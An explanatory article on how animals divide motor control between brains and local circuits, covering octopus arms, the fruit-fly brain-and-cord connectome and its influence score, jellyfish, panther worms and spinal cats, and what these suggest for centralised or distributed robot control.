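# Distributed and centralised control in animals, and what it suggests for the design of robots and embodied AI

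## What it means for control to be central or distributed

Control, in an animal or a robot, is the process that turns what a body senses into what it does. Biologists and engineers classify it by where it takes place. In centralised control, one controller receives signals from the whole body and directs every part. In distributed control, many controllers, each near the part it moves, act mainly on local signals. Layered control combines the two, with fast local controllers handling the details while a slower, higher controller sets their goals or overrides them. Few real bodies are at either extreme, so debates about them tend to be about how much each level does.

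Anyone who builds embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical or simulated body, has to choose where in that body to put the control. Animals have evolved very different ways of controlling their bodies, and some do it without a brain.

### Neurons, reflexes and rhythms

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells, typically by sending an electrical pulse along a thin fibre and releasing a chemical at a contact point called a synapse. Sensory neurons respond to light, touch, chemicals or the state of the body, and motor neurons drive muscles. Many nervous systems also have interneurons, which lie between sensory and motor neurons. *Neural Cell Type Diversity in Cnidaria* (2022) describes them as central to tasks such as combining information and forming memories. An effector is anything that carries out an action, such as a muscle, a gland or a robot's motor.

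The shortest route from sensing to action is a reflex, in which a sensory neuron fires and, one or a few synapses later, a muscle contracts. Many reflexes are part of a local feedback loop, in which sensors in a body part directly adjust that part's action. For example, when an unexpected load bends a knee and stretches the thigh muscle, stretch sensors in the muscle fire faster. The muscle's motor neurons respond by tightening it, which straightens the knee, and the sensors' firing slows again. Biologists call this sensing of the position, stretch or load of one's own body parts proprioception.

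Walking and swimming also need a rhythm, and physiologists once disagreed about its source. Charles Sherrington thought that walking was a chain of reflexes, in which the sensations from each phase of a step trigger the next. Thomas Graham Brown showed that the spinal cord could produce the alternating rhythm without feedback from the limbs. His finding led to the idea of the central pattern generator, a neural circuit that can produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. The name is a little misleading, because "central" refers to the whole central nervous system, and in mammals the generator for walking is in the spinal cord rather than the brain.

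In *The recovery of standing and locomotion after spinal cord injury* (2019), Harnie, Doelman and colleagues cut completely through the spinal cords of twelve adult cats, ending all communication between the brain and the neurons that drive the hind legs. Six weeks later, eight of the twelve could step with their hind legs on a treadmill. Ten could do so when the experimenters pinched the skin of the perineal region, near the base of the tail, which makes the neurons of the cord more excitable. Some cats had practised on the treadmill, some had received only rhythmic manipulation of the calf muscles, and the rest had received neither. The groups did not differ significantly, but twelve cats are too few to rule out a modest benefit from practice.

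The cats' legs could still signal to the cord, so the experiment shows that cord and legs together suffice for stepping, but not that the cord would keep the rhythm without those signals. The computer simulations in *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion* (2024) partly support both Sherrington and Brown. In them, a cat with a cut cord needs some sensory feedback to walk at any speed, as does an intact cat walking slowly. In an intact cat walking at moderate speed, the spinal circuit can generate the basic rhythm by itself if it gets enough drive from the brain.

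### From nerve nets to brains

Neurons can form several kinds of larger structure. A nerve net consists of neurons that spread through the body and connect to one another without a brain. A ganglion is a cluster of neurons that serves a body region. A nerve cord is a long tract of nervous tissue that runs through the body or a limb. According to *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* (2026), local circuits in the nerve cords of insects and mammals combine signals from the brain and the body's sensors to drive the muscles. The central nervous system is the concentrated part of a nervous system, where signals from many body parts meet.

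The word "brain" is harder to define. *Invertebrate neurophylogeny* (Richter, Loesel and colleagues, 2010), a glossary intended to make anatomists' terms consistent, defines it as the most prominent cluster of neurons at the front of the animal.

Jellyfish and hydra, a small freshwater polyp, have nerve nets, which put them at the diffuse end of the range. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) argues that the common textbook picture of such a net as a random mesh is mostly wrong. Hydra has at least three separate nets, each active during different movements, such as contracting or stretching the body. Many jellyfish also gather neurons into bundles. The small jellyfish *Clytia* has about 10,000 neurons when it is a centimetre across, and most of its nervous system lies in two rings around the edge of the bell (Cunningham, Anderson and Weissbourd, 2024, *Jellyfish for the study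 of nervous system evolution and function*).

Sea stars have a nerve ring around the mouth and a radial nerve cord along each arm. Rows of tube feet, the small hydraulic suckers the animal walks on, run along both sides of each cord. For the whole animal to move in one direction, neurons in different arms have to communicate, as *Evolution of neurohormone function revealed by actions of kisspeptin-type peptides* (2026) points out for the common starfish.

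An octopus has a highly concentrated brain, which Richter and colleagues trace to the fusion of ganglia that were separate in the ancestors of snails and octopuses. Its arms also have large nervous systems, which by the usual count hold more neurons than the brain. Insects have a brain and a chain of ganglia along the belly. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain and 20,000 in its nerve cord (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*). Hannah and Joo note in a textbook chapter, *Comparing Nervous Systems (Animals vs. Humans)*, that insect ganglia can produce movements without input from the brain.

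Vertebrates, which have a brain and a spinal cord, are at the concentrated end of the range. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the familiar figure of 86 billion is less certain than it looks, with estimates from 61 to 99 billion.

Of all these animals, only jellyfish, hydra and sea stars lack a brain. This is partly a matter of definition, because Richter and colleagues define a brain as being at the front end of an animal, and jellyfish and sea stars have no front end. These animals may still have a centre. Cunningham and colleagues describe the nerve rings of jellyfish as probably the central coordinators of the animal's actions.

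Biologists disagree more openly about echinoderms, which include sea stars, brittle stars and sea urchins. *Ethical Considerations for Echinoderms* (2023) calls the ring and radial cords a central nervous system that starts and coordinates responses across the body. *Non-centralized and functionally localized nervous system of ophiuroids* (2017), a study of brittle stars, holds that echinoderms appear to have no central nervous system that controls how the animal uses its body parts. *Single-nucleus profiling highlights the all-brain echinoderm nervous system* (2025) reports that young sea urchins have an "all-brain" organisation, based on which genes are active in their cells. Gene activity can identify types of cell but can't show whether one group of cells directs the others, so the "all-brain" label and the claim of no central control may both be true.

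In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) explain what a brain adds by tracing the route that information takes. In hydra, local sensors act on local effectors. In a flatworm, the main sense organs feed a brain, which combines their signals and sends commands down the body. Insects add loops that return the results of processing to earlier stages, so that a signal can persist for a while and serve as working memory. In vertebrates and octopuses, many such loops run in parallel. Barron and colleagues also claim that complex bodies with limbs are only possible with a centralised nervous system. Brittle stars, which crawl on five jointed arms without a brain, are hard to reconcile with that claim unless their nerve ring counts as the centre.

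### Where the neurons are, where action begins, and what survives a cut

People who call an animal's control "centralised" may be referring to where its neurons are, where it turns sensing into action, or what it can still do after losing a centre. Jellyfish are an example of why the answer to one of these questions can't be inferred from the answer to another.

The moon jellyfish, *Aurelia aurita*, has neurons almost everywhere, including in nets across the bell, in the tentacles and in the lining of the gut. The only obvious clusters are the rhopalia, usually eight small sensory structures on the edge of the bell. The animal's anatomy is thoroughly distributed, but a swimming stroke usually starts at one of the rhopalia and spreads from there. *From single neurons to behavior in the jellyfish Aurelia aurita* (2019) traces this finding to George Romanes's cutting experiments in the nineteenth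 century. When experimenters cut up jellyfish of this group, most of the pieces stop swimming, because the rhopalia contain the parts that generate the swimming rhythm.

The nervous system of *Clytia* and its relatives, the hydrozoan jellyfish, looks more centralised because much of it is concentrated in rings at the margin, but their swimming does not depend on a few special places, as it does in the jellyfish with more scattered neurons. Cunningham and colleagues report that even tiny pieces cut from a hydrozoan jellyfish go on swimming. They infer that units able to generate a swimming pulse are packed densely all the way round the ring, so that even a small wedge of the animal contains some.

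If a behaviour disappears when part of the nervous system is removed, the missing part may have supplied the instructions, or it may only have kept the rest of the system excitable enough to work. Four of Harnie and colleagues' cats could not step six weeks after the operation, but two of those four did step when the experimenters pinched their skin. In those two, the spinal circuit for stepping was there but had lacked excitation. If a behaviour survives, the missing centre may still have helped control it before the operation. The brain of an intact cat, for example, influences where the cat walks and when it stops.

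It would help to have a way of measuring centralisation in an animal that nobody has cut. Neveln, Tirumalai and Sponberg (2019), in *Information-based centralization of locomotion in animals and robots*, propose one. Their measure rests on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. They take a control signal, such as the activity of one leg muscle, and estimate how much information it shares with the average movement of all the legs (I_G) and with the movement of its own leg (I_L). Centralisation is the difference:

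I_CENT = I_G − I_L

A positive value means that the signal carries more information about the whole body than about the part it drives. Neveln and colleagues recorded 2,982 strides from 17 running cockroaches and found a positive value, with the activity of a middle-leg muscle carrying more information about all six legs together than about its own leg. The value also stayed the same across running speeds. Some biologists had expected control to become more local in fast running, when signals have little time to travel, and others had expected it to become more central.

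This is not necessarily evidence for a central controller, because legs that share a body push and pull on one another and can fall into step without any signal between them. This is called mechanical coupling. Neveln and colleagues found that it could change the centralisation value of a legged robot on its own. The measure shows how tightly the parts of a body act together, but not whether the cause is a brain, a network of ganglia or the stiffness of the skeleton.

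### One computer, many motors

Control in a conventional robot is mostly centralised. Its sensors, such as cameras, a gyroscope and an angle sensor in each joint, send their readings to one computer, which combines them to estimate where the body and the objects around it are. The computer plans a movement towards the goal, works out the position or force that each joint needs, and sends a command to every motor. It repeats this cycle, often hundreds of times a second. A little control is local, since many motors have a small circuit that holds the position set by the computer, but that circuit doesn't help choose the movement. Bates and colleagues describe similar alternatives for the fly, in which control might flow through one central pathway for perception, choice of action and coordination, or be spread across many feedback modules in a loose hierarchy. Roboticists have debated a similar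 question since at least the 1980s, when Rodney Brooks proposed the subsumption architecture, which consists of semi-independent behaviour modules, some of which can override others.

In many newer robots a policy replaces some or all of the planning. A policy is a rule, often a trained neural network, that maps what an agent senses to what it does. If *o* stands for everything the sensors report at one moment and *a* for the commands to all the motors, then

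*a* = π(*o*)

where π is the policy. Training adjusts π until the resulting movements score well on some task, or until they resemble examples that a person has provided. Nothing in the idea of a policy makes it central. The formula above describes a single policy that reads every sensor and commands every motor. A distributed design gives each limb *i* its own policy and its own sensors, *a*ᵢ = πᵢ(*o*ᵢ). A layered design adds a goal *g* from a higher controller, *a*ᵢ = πᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *g*).

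The choice between central and distributed control matters more as a body gains degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can move. A hinge has one degree of freedom. A typical four-legged robot has twelve motorised joints, three to a leg, and a humanoid may have thirty or more. If each joint could take only ten positions, the four-legged robot would have 10¹² possible postures and a humanoid with thirty joints would have 10³⁰. No controller has to search all of these, but a planner or training process has to find good movements among them, and each added joint multiplies the number of postures by ten. An octopus arm has no joints and can bend, twist, stretch or shorten at any point along its length, so it has even more degrees of freedom.

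The joints also affect one another. When a four-legged robot lifts one leg, the load on the other three changes, so a central controller can't work out the commands for each leg separately. There are usually many ways to make the same movement, and the control system has to choose one. Signals take time to travel to the central computer and back, and a foot may slip in the meantime.

Neveln and colleagues describe locomotion as a funnel in which many control signals lead to a few outcomes for the whole body, such as its speed and heading. Local controllers can therefore handle details that never need to reach a central controller. But speed and heading depend on all the limbs, and each local controller has information only about its own.

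Researchers use several kinds of evidence to study how animals and machines divide the work of control. A connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, shows the routes signals could take. Cutting experiments show what a part can do alone, and measurements of intact animals show the coordination that cutting destroys. Learning experiments test whether experience can change behaviour in an animal without a brain. Researchers can also use mathematical models, robots and trained controllers to move control from one place to another and compare the results.

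## What wiring maps of the octopus arm and the fly show

Biologists have mapped the complete connectome of only a few animals, and the octopus isn't one of them. They have studied its wiring by counting neurons, staining slices of tissue and tracing nerve fibres. These methods reveal the main routes but not the individual connections. Bates and colleagues have mapped the fruit fly's brain and nerve cord together, synapse by synapse.

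### Counting the octopus's neurons

An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons. The review *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* (2022) puts about 350 million of them in the ganglia of the eight arms. *Motor control pathways in the nervous system of Octopus vulgaris arm* (Zullo, Eichenstein and colleagues, 2019) uses the anatomist J. Z. Young's older count of more than 40 million neurons in each arm (at least 320 million across all eight) and 180 million in the brain.

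The ratio of arm neurons to brain neurons depends heavily on whether the brain includes the two big optic lobes behind the eyes, which process vision. Space Daily's *Most of an octopus's brain cells live in its arms* (2026), a popular article, counts the lobes separately and leaves only about 8% of the animal's neurons, or 40 million, for the central brain. That fits Young's 180 million only if his figure includes the optic lobes, which would then have about 140 million. On these numbers, the arms have about twice as many neurons as the brain with its optic lobes, and eight or nine times as many as the central brain alone. Other anatomists give a ratio of four to one, which matches neither. The estimates all put most of an octopus's neurons in its arms, but they differ too much to support an exact ratio.

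Less than 1% of the neurons in an octopus arm drive muscles, or about 380,000 per arm, according to a figure cited by Zullo and colleagues. Most of the others sense things or process signals. The count is therefore good evidence that the arms handle a lot of information locally, but it doesn't show that they choose what the octopus does.

The number of fibres between the arms and the brain is more informative. Zullo and colleagues give about 32,000 fibres carrying signals from the brain to the arms and about 140,000 carrying signals back, but it is unclear whether these counts are for one arm or all eight. There are about 230 arm neurons per fibre if they are for one arm, and nearly 1,900 if they are for all eight. Either way, the brain can't send a separate command to each motor neuron or receive a separate signal from each sensor. It could still have final control over the arms, since starting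 or stopping a movement may take only a few fibres.

An octopus can begin a movement at almost any point along an arm. Anatomists had suggested that the brain selects the starting point through "labelled lines", fibres that each serve one stretch of the arm. Zullo and colleagues tested the idea on 19 arm segments from the common octopus. They exposed the nerve cord, left a small strip of muscle attached to it, and stimulated the fibres at distances of up to 30 mm from the strip. The voltage needed to make the muscle contract did not depend on distance. They concluded that many fibres run a long way down the arm and connect to groups of motor neurons as they pass. If so, a command from the brain reaches many parts of the arm at once, and circuits in the arm must help determine where the movement starts. The evidence is indirect, because the stimulated bundle also contains fibres that begin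 and end within the arm.

Signals travelled along the cord at 2.5 to 3 metres per second, so they take about a tenth of a second to travel the length of a 25 cm arm. A reply from the brain takes just as long, and a circuit beside the sucker avoids that delay.

### Inside the arm

An axial nerve cord runs down the middle of each octopus arm, alongside 200 to 300 suckers. The cell bodies of its neurons form a layer around a core of neuropil, the dense tangle of fibres where neurons make synapses. A thick tract on the side away from the suckers connects the arm to the brain. Its fibres end on neurons in the cord rather than on the muscles, so every command from the brain goes through the arm's own circuits. Each sucker also has its own small ganglion.

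Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale (2025), in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, found that this cord is segmented. In the California two-spot octopus, columns of cell bodies alternate with thin partitions called septa, which contain few neurons but plenty of connective tissue and blood vessels. The nerves to the muscles and suckers leave through the septa. The segments narrow towards the tip of the arm as the suckers shrink, so there are about 7.5 segments per sucker along the whole arm. An arm with 250 suckers would have nearly 1,900 segments.

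Many octopus-inspired robots and computer models also consist of repeated segments, each controlling its own slice of the arm. In real arms, however, Olson and colleagues found that nerves from neighbouring septa take different paths and branch differently, and that it takes several septa to reach all the muscle around the arm. Nerve fibres entering the cord also spread into the segments on either side. Neighbouring segments therefore have to work together to bend a slice of the arm. Olson and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes movements smoother along the arm, while still allowing small areas of muscle to contract separately.

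The wiring of the suckers is more orderly. Nerves from neighbouring septa go to neighbouring parts of the sucker's rim, and they keep the same order inside the cord. This forms a map of each sucker, which Olson and colleagues call "suckerotopy". Nerves from one side of the cord cover about 65% of the sucker, and nerves from the other side cover 35%. The cord could use this map to detect which edge of a sucker had touched something and move the sucker accordingly, without the brain. This proposal is based on anatomy, since the team did not record the neurons' activity.

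Squid arms also have suckers, and their nerve cords have about 4.5 segments per sucker. Squid also have two long tentacles that shoot out to catch prey. A tentacle's nerve cord has clear segments in the sucker-covered tip, but Olson and colleagues could barely make out any in the stalk, which has no suckers. They examined only three squid, but the pattern suggests that the segments are an adaptation for controlling flexible limbs with suckers.

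*Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* (2026) describes the whole arm as a hierarchy. The ganglion in each sucker controls that sucker, and the segments of the cord add a second level of control. Circuits running lengthwise through the cord link each sucker's section to the next, and the thick outer tract links more distant parts of the arm. The brain sits above these levels, so anatomically the octopus seems to have layered control, with several layers inside the arm. Consistent with this, Zullo and colleagues note that electrically stimulating the brain's higher motor centres produces whole actions, such as several arms extending together, and that these centres contain no orderly map of the body.

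Octopus arms are also connected to each other by nerve cords that bypass the brain, which anatomists described in 2022. These cords would let the arms coordinate directly, though their existence doesn't show how much the animal uses them.

There is also some doubt about whether the arm cords belong to the central nervous system. Anatomists have often classed them as peripheral. *Cephalopod Brains*, a review comparing cephalopods with vertebrates, points out that the cords closely resemble a spinal cord. Both have two symmetrical halves, fibre tracts separate from the areas with synapses, and nerves that leave at regular intervals. The vertebrate spinal cord counts as part of the central nervous system. If the arm cords do too, most of an octopus's neurons are in its central nervous system, which extends along all eight arms.

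### A map of one fly

Earlier fly connectomes covered either the brain or the nerve cord, so most of the neurons that run between them were incomplete. Bates and colleagues removed both from one adult female, still joined at the neck, cut them into 7,010 slices less than 50 nanometres thick, and imaged the slices with an electron microscope. Artificial neural networks traced the cells from slice to slice and marked the synapses, and 155 people spent about three and a half years correcting the errors.

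The map contains about 160,000 neurons. Of these, 1,316 are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and 1,849 are ascending neurons, which carry signals the other way. Another 1,031 are effector neurons, which Bates and colleagues take to include motor neurons, cells that release hormones and neurons that act on internal organs.

The fly therefore has more descending neurons than effector neurons. Bates and colleagues see this as a problem for the classical view that the brain selects an action and sends a simple command, which should need only a few fibres. They suggest that the many descending neurons provide slightly different versions of the same actions, so a fly can, for example, take off in several ways. An octopus arm, by contrast, has at least twelve motor neurons for every fibre from the brain, so the fly's brain seems to have much more detailed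 access to its muscles than the octopus's brain does.

The map has gaps. Of the roughly 218 million synapses the software detected, Bates and colleagues could assign the sending side to an identified neuron in 74% of cases and the receiving side in 23%. Only 18% of synapses have an identified neuron on both sides, compared with 35% to 44% in other large fly connectomes. The relative strengths of connections still agree well with the earlier maps, as they should if the gaps are random. But the gaps are probably not entirely random, because the main neurons of the mushroom body, a brain region involved in learning, average 37 outgoing synapses in this map and about 200 in an earlier one.

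The map also comes from a single, atypical fly. Bates and colleagues chose one that turned right 70% of the time in a maze, a stronger bias than 97% of the flies they tested showed.

### How the influence score works

One neuron can affect another through thousands of routes, so a list of synapses doesn't show which neurons matter most to which muscles. Bates and colleagues developed an "influence" score to estimate how strongly any neuron affects any other.

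The first step is to give each connection a weight. If neuron *i* receives *c*ᵢⱼ synapses from neuron *j* and *N*ᵢ synapses in total, the weight is

*w*ᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢⱼ / *N*ᵢ

A connection gets more weight when it supplies a larger share of the receiving neuron's input. Connections with fewer than five synapses are excluded because they are more likely to be errors or chance variation.

The next step is to simulate switching on one neuron, the source, and keeping it on while activity spreads through the network. Let **r** be the list of every neuron's activity, **W** the table of weights and **s** the stimulus, which is 1 for the source and 0 for all other neurons. The activity changes according to

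τ d**r**/d*t* = −**r** + **Wr** + **s**

where τ sets how fast the network responds. The term −**r** makes activity fade, while **Wr** adds the input that each neuron receives from the others. After a while these balance and the activity stops changing. Setting the left side to zero and solving gives this steady state:

**r** = (**I** − **W**)⁻¹**s** = **s** + **Ws** + **W**²**s** + **W**³**s** + …

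Here **I** is the identity matrix, **Ws** is the activity that arrives through one connection, **W**²**s** is the activity that arrives through two connections in a row, and so on. The sum therefore includes every route from the source to the target. To stop activity from growing forever as it goes round loops, Bates and colleagues scale the weights so that the largest eigenvalue of **W**, which measures how strongly the network amplifies its own activity, is 0.99.

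A network of three neurons is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that A is a touch sensor on a leg, B is an interneuron and C is a motor neuron:

- B receives 100 synapses, 50 of them from A, so the weight from A to B is 0.5.
- C receives 200 synapses, 20 from A and 80 from B, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.4.
- All the other synapses come from neurons that are silent.

If A's activity stays at 1, B settles at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and C settles at 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. In this example, the route through B contributes 0.2 to C's activity, twice the 0.1 from the direct connection. The weights need no scaling because there are no loops.

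Activity shrinks rapidly with each extra connection, so the last step is to take the natural logarithm and add 24, which makes nearly all the scores positive. A's influence on C is ln(0.3) + 24, or about 22.8. A one-point difference in score means that activity differs by a factor of about 2.7. In the fly, the most common score was 20 for pairs of neurons with a direct connection and 5 for pairs without one.

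The score doesn't show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. If B inhibited C instead of exciting it, A would raise C's activity by 0.1 directly and lower it by 0.2 through B, making the motor neuron less active overall. The score would still be 22.8, because the method treats all weights as positive. Bates and colleagues did this partly because they don't know which connections excite and which inhibit, particularly for neurons that release glutamate or dopamine. The model is also linear, whereas real neurons often respond only when their input is strong enough. A high score means one neuron is well placed to affect another. Bates and colleagues write that the scores "do not demonstrate functional connections" and can't replace experiments.

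### Local loops and the neurons that join them

When Bates and colleagues compared the scores for 14 body parts, they found that sensors generally had more influence on effector neurons in their own body part than on those elsewhere. For example, sensors in the pharynx, which the fly uses for swallowing, have the strongest influence on the pharynx's motor neurons, mostly through interneurons. Because swallowing also stimulates those sensors, Bates and colleagues describe the circuit as a local feedback loop. They found similar loops in almost every part of the body. The connectome contains only half of each loop, and they inferred the other half, which is the physical effect of the movement on the sensors.

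Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, also influence the pharynx through longer loops. These signals could slow feeding when the crop is filling too fast, which sensors in the pharynx could not detect.

In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, Rachel Wilson, one of the senior researchers on the project, says that the local loops probably drive most actions and that the cognitive regions of the brain are probably not the immediate cause. The map makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. The influence score mostly measures how few connections separate two neurons, so the result shows that sensors have short paths to the muscles near them, which would make reactions fast. It doesn't show how often a fly's movements start in those circuits rather than with a signal from the brain.

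The neurons that run through the neck connect these loops to one another. In the map, descending and ascending neurons both have many outgoing synapses in both the brain and the cord, although biologists sometimes describe descending neurons as carrying commands down and ascending neurons as carrying reports up. A single neuron usually influences several body parts. For example, one descending neuron influences the eyes, neck and legs.

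Bates and colleagues sorted these neurons into 17 clusters by their connections. They linked 13 of the clusters to behaviours such as walking, feeding, grooming, steering in flight and responding to threats. The other four seem to deal with types of sensation, such as touch or vibration. The threat cluster receives signals from neurons that detect approaching objects, and it influences the legs, the wings and cells that release hormones, which may supply the energy for an escape. The labels are partly guesswork, because biologists knew the function of only 9.3% of the neurons beforehand. However, neurons with similar known functions tended to end up close together.

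Landing shows how a descending and an ascending neuron might work together. When a surface looms in front of a flying fly, DNp10, a descending neuron from the brain, triggers landing, and its connections suggest that it makes the legs extend. An ascending neuron receives signals from sensors in the legs and appears to inhibit DNp10, so it could stop the legs from extending further once the feet touch the surface.

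### The regions for learning and navigation

Bates and colleagues divided the fly's brain and nerve cord into 13 networks of closely connected neurons. Ten of them had above-median influence on at least one group of effector neurons. This counts against the idea that all decisions pass through one central region, because such a region should appear in the map as a bottleneck.

The networks for learning and navigation had much less influence. Learning about smells depends largely on the mushroom body, and navigation on the central complex. The output neurons of these regions strongly influence only a few ascending and descending neurons. Those that the mushroom body strongly influences are mainly involved in walking and steering. Bates and colleagues conclude that the two regions supervise only some of the fly's actions, and note that damage to them has limited and specific effects on behaviour.

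For example, one descending neuron makes the fly walk backwards away from something harmful, and a neuron from the mushroom body could inhibit it. From what is known about learning in this region, Bates and colleagues predict that smells the fly associates with safety would activate the mushroom body neuron and so suppress the retreat. In the central complex, other neurons compare the direction the fly is facing with the direction it wants to go. Their connections lead to descending neurons that probably steer the fly in flight.

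A region with a low influence score may still be important, because regions deep in the brain are several connections away from the muscles and would score low even if their signals were decisive. Wilson calls it "kind of a mystery" how the cognitive regions affect behaviour so much through such weak and scattered connections. The missing mushroom body synapses could also make the learning network's influence look smaller than it is, although Bates and colleagues measured the mushroom body's output neurons separately and found the same pattern.

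### The comparison with subsumption architecture

Bates and colleagues compare these clusters with the modules of Brooks's subsumption architecture, some of which can use or override others. In the map, the clusters for walking and for responding to threats strongly influence the posture cluster, which makes sense because a fly has to change its posture to walk or escape.

The fly wiring map also includes a circuit that could make the fly brace itself when something touches it unexpectedly. A descending neuron in the threat cluster could stiffen all the legs by tightening opposing muscles. It also activates an ascending neuron that inhibits another descending neuron involved in starting to walk. If the circuit works as the wiring suggests, the threat module overrides the walking module.

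The comparison has weak points. The designer of a subsumption robot decides which module can override which, but some of the fly's clusters, such as those for flight steering and head movement, strongly influence each other. The scores also have no sign, so they don't show whether one module activates or suppresses another. Bates and colleagues could suggest which it was only in circuits they traced neuron by neuron, using predictions of the chemical each neuron releases.

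The map also fits some versions of the classical view. A central controller could choose the action and leave the details to circuits in the nerve cord, and we would expect strong local loops in that case too. The better evidence against a single controller is that so many networks have their own routes to the effector neurons. Researchers will have to switch neurons on and off in living flies to find out which networks determine what a fly does next. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist not involved in the project, told The Transmitter that the loops and clusters need such tests because anatomy may not always predict behaviour accurately. According to the same article, researchers have already found mismatches between wiring and function in flies and roundworms.

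*The digital sphinx* (2026) shows that simulating a connectome in a virtual body, a tempting alternative to experiments on living flies, can mislead. The researchers, who include John Tuthill of the fly connectome team, connected the wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Realistic movement in a simulation therefore doesn't prove that the connectome is responsible, because the trained parts may be producing the movement.

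### How brains may have become centralised

Wilson also wonders where in evolution centralised decision-making arose, if it exists in humans at all. The Transmitter's *The three-banded panther worm rewrites brain evolution* (2026) describes a sea worm that may help answer part of this question. The worm is a predator the size of a grain of rice, and its lineage separated from that of insects and vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Its neurons are concentrated in its head, but its brain lacks the specialised regions found in other animals' brains.

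Chandra, Nejad and colleagues (2026) studied this brain in *Distributed neural computation and the evolution of the first brains*. It is a ring of nervous tissue just under the skin of the head. Its bundles contain hundreds of fibres, compared with two or three in a typical nerve net. Different types of neuron are scattered throughout. The layout varies between worms, and some have ten times as many sensory patches in their brains as others of the same age and size.

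Chandra and colleagues then removed parts of the brain and tested whether the worms could still find food. A tail without a brain could not move at all, but the worms didn't seem to need any particular part of the brain. Worms that had lost the right half of the head, the upper half or wedges of various sizes still found prey, and losing the right half did not make them turn more to one side. Removing the mouth made them worse at foraging, probably because there are special chemical sensors around it. The team ran most of these tests two days after the operation, before the missing tissue had grown back.

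The amount of brain remaining did matter when the task was hard. Worms missing about 80% of their brains could find prey when it was plentiful, but not when it was sparse. When worms chased a live brine shrimp, those that had lost more of the brain followed it less accurately.

Chandra and colleagues propose that the brain consists of many similar circuits, which they call "tiles", each able to do most of the processing that foraging requires. To test whether the tiles work together, they cut the head into pieces but left every piece attached to the body. Worms with two or four pieces foraged normally. Worms with six pieces could still make coordinated movements but failed to find food, even though they had lost no brain tissue. At least some of the processing must therefore depend on communication between tiles.

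The panther worm is centralised in that it can't act without its brain, but control within the brain is distributed. Concentrating neurons in one place and dividing them into specialised regions therefore seem to be separate steps. Chandra and colleagues suggest that nerve nets first became concentrated in the head and that specialised regions evolved later. Their account depends on the worm's lineage having branched off before those of all other animals with brains, which they consider likely. It also assumes that the worm's ancestors never had specialised brain regions, because a lineage that had them and lost them could look the same today.

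## What severed arms and headless animals can still do

If an octopus arm still reaches after biologists cut its connection to the brain, the arm's own nerves, sensors and muscles are enough to produce the movement, even if the brain normally helps. If an action disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the injury, the anaesthetic or the loss of blood supply may have stopped it.

### Reaching without a brain

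An octopus reaches by unrolling its arm. A bend forms, usually near the base, and a wave of muscle contraction carries it towards the tip. *Organization of octopus arm movements* (1996) measured this in intact animals and found that the bend's speed followed the same pattern in each reach, after scaling for differences in speed and distance. Two arms that extended together had identical speed profiles, and the movement had the same stereotyped features when the octopus wasn't reaching for anything.

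The reach is a good test because random thrashing would be unlikely to reproduce such a regular movement. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between arm and brain, then stimulated the arm electrically or mechanically. The arm extended with a travelling bend, and its geometry and timing were "almost identical to normal behavior". They concluded that the basic program for a voluntary reach is in the arm. Wong's *Octopus Arm Has a Mind of Its Own* describes the division of labour this suggests, in which the brain sets the general direction and the arm handles the details. The brain would then not need to work out a position for every point along a limb that can bend anywhere.

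According to Zullo and colleagues, the electrical stimulation went into the tract that normally connects the arm to the brain, so it may have substituted for the brain's command. The experiment therefore shows that a very crude command can produce a detailed movement, but not that an arm would start a reach without one. The comparison with intact animals was also incomplete. *Stereotypical reaching movements of the octopus* found that the section of arm between the base and the bend lengthens during a reach, which earlier studies of the bend had ignored. A severed arm could therefore match an intact one in how the bend moves but differ in how much the arm stretches.

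The arm's nerve cord may be unable to produce the reach without the rest of the arm. Gutfreund, Matzner and colleagues, in *Patterns of motor activity in the isolated nerve cord*, stimulated cords separated from most of the arm's muscle. The resulting activity could not by itself explain the extension that similar stimulation produces in a whole arm. They suggest that the cords may have lacked feedback from sensors in the muscles. If so, reaching depends on a local feedback loop as well as a stored program.

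### Recoiling from harm and refusing octopus skin

Severed arms also protect themselves. Scientific American's *Even Severed Octopus Arms Have Smart Moves* describes a 2013 experiment on arms from ten common octopuses killed for other studies. When researchers hung up an arm and pinched it, it shortened and curled into a corkscrew within one second, then slowly relaxed. Acid had a similar effect, as did tap water, which is harmful to a sea animal. Arms lying flat moved away from the stimulus, many by bending at a temporary joint.

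Octopuses pull the tips of their arms away from light even when they can't see the arm, but according to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, this response probably goes through the brain rather than being controlled within the arm alone. Live octopuses also groom and hide an arm that has been exposed to acid, and *Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris* (2026) attributes this longer-lasting protection to the brain.

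An octopus has eight arms with hundreds of suckers on each, and the suckers stick to almost anything they touch. Nesher, Levy and colleagues (2014), in *Self-recognition mechanism between skin and suckers*, found out why the arms don't grab one another. They amputated arms from common octopuses and offered the arms various objects during the hour or so that they stayed active. In more than 30 trials, according to The Week's *Why don't octopuses get stuck to themselves?*, the suckers never attached to octopus skin, whether it came from the same animal or another. They did attach to skinned arms.

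The team also covered half of a plastic dish with octopus skin. Scientific American's *Why Don't Octopuses Get Stuck To Themselves?* reports that a sucker on the skin would not attach, while its neighbour on the bare plastic stuck immediately. Each sucker therefore seems to respond separately, without needing a signal that makes the whole arm let go.

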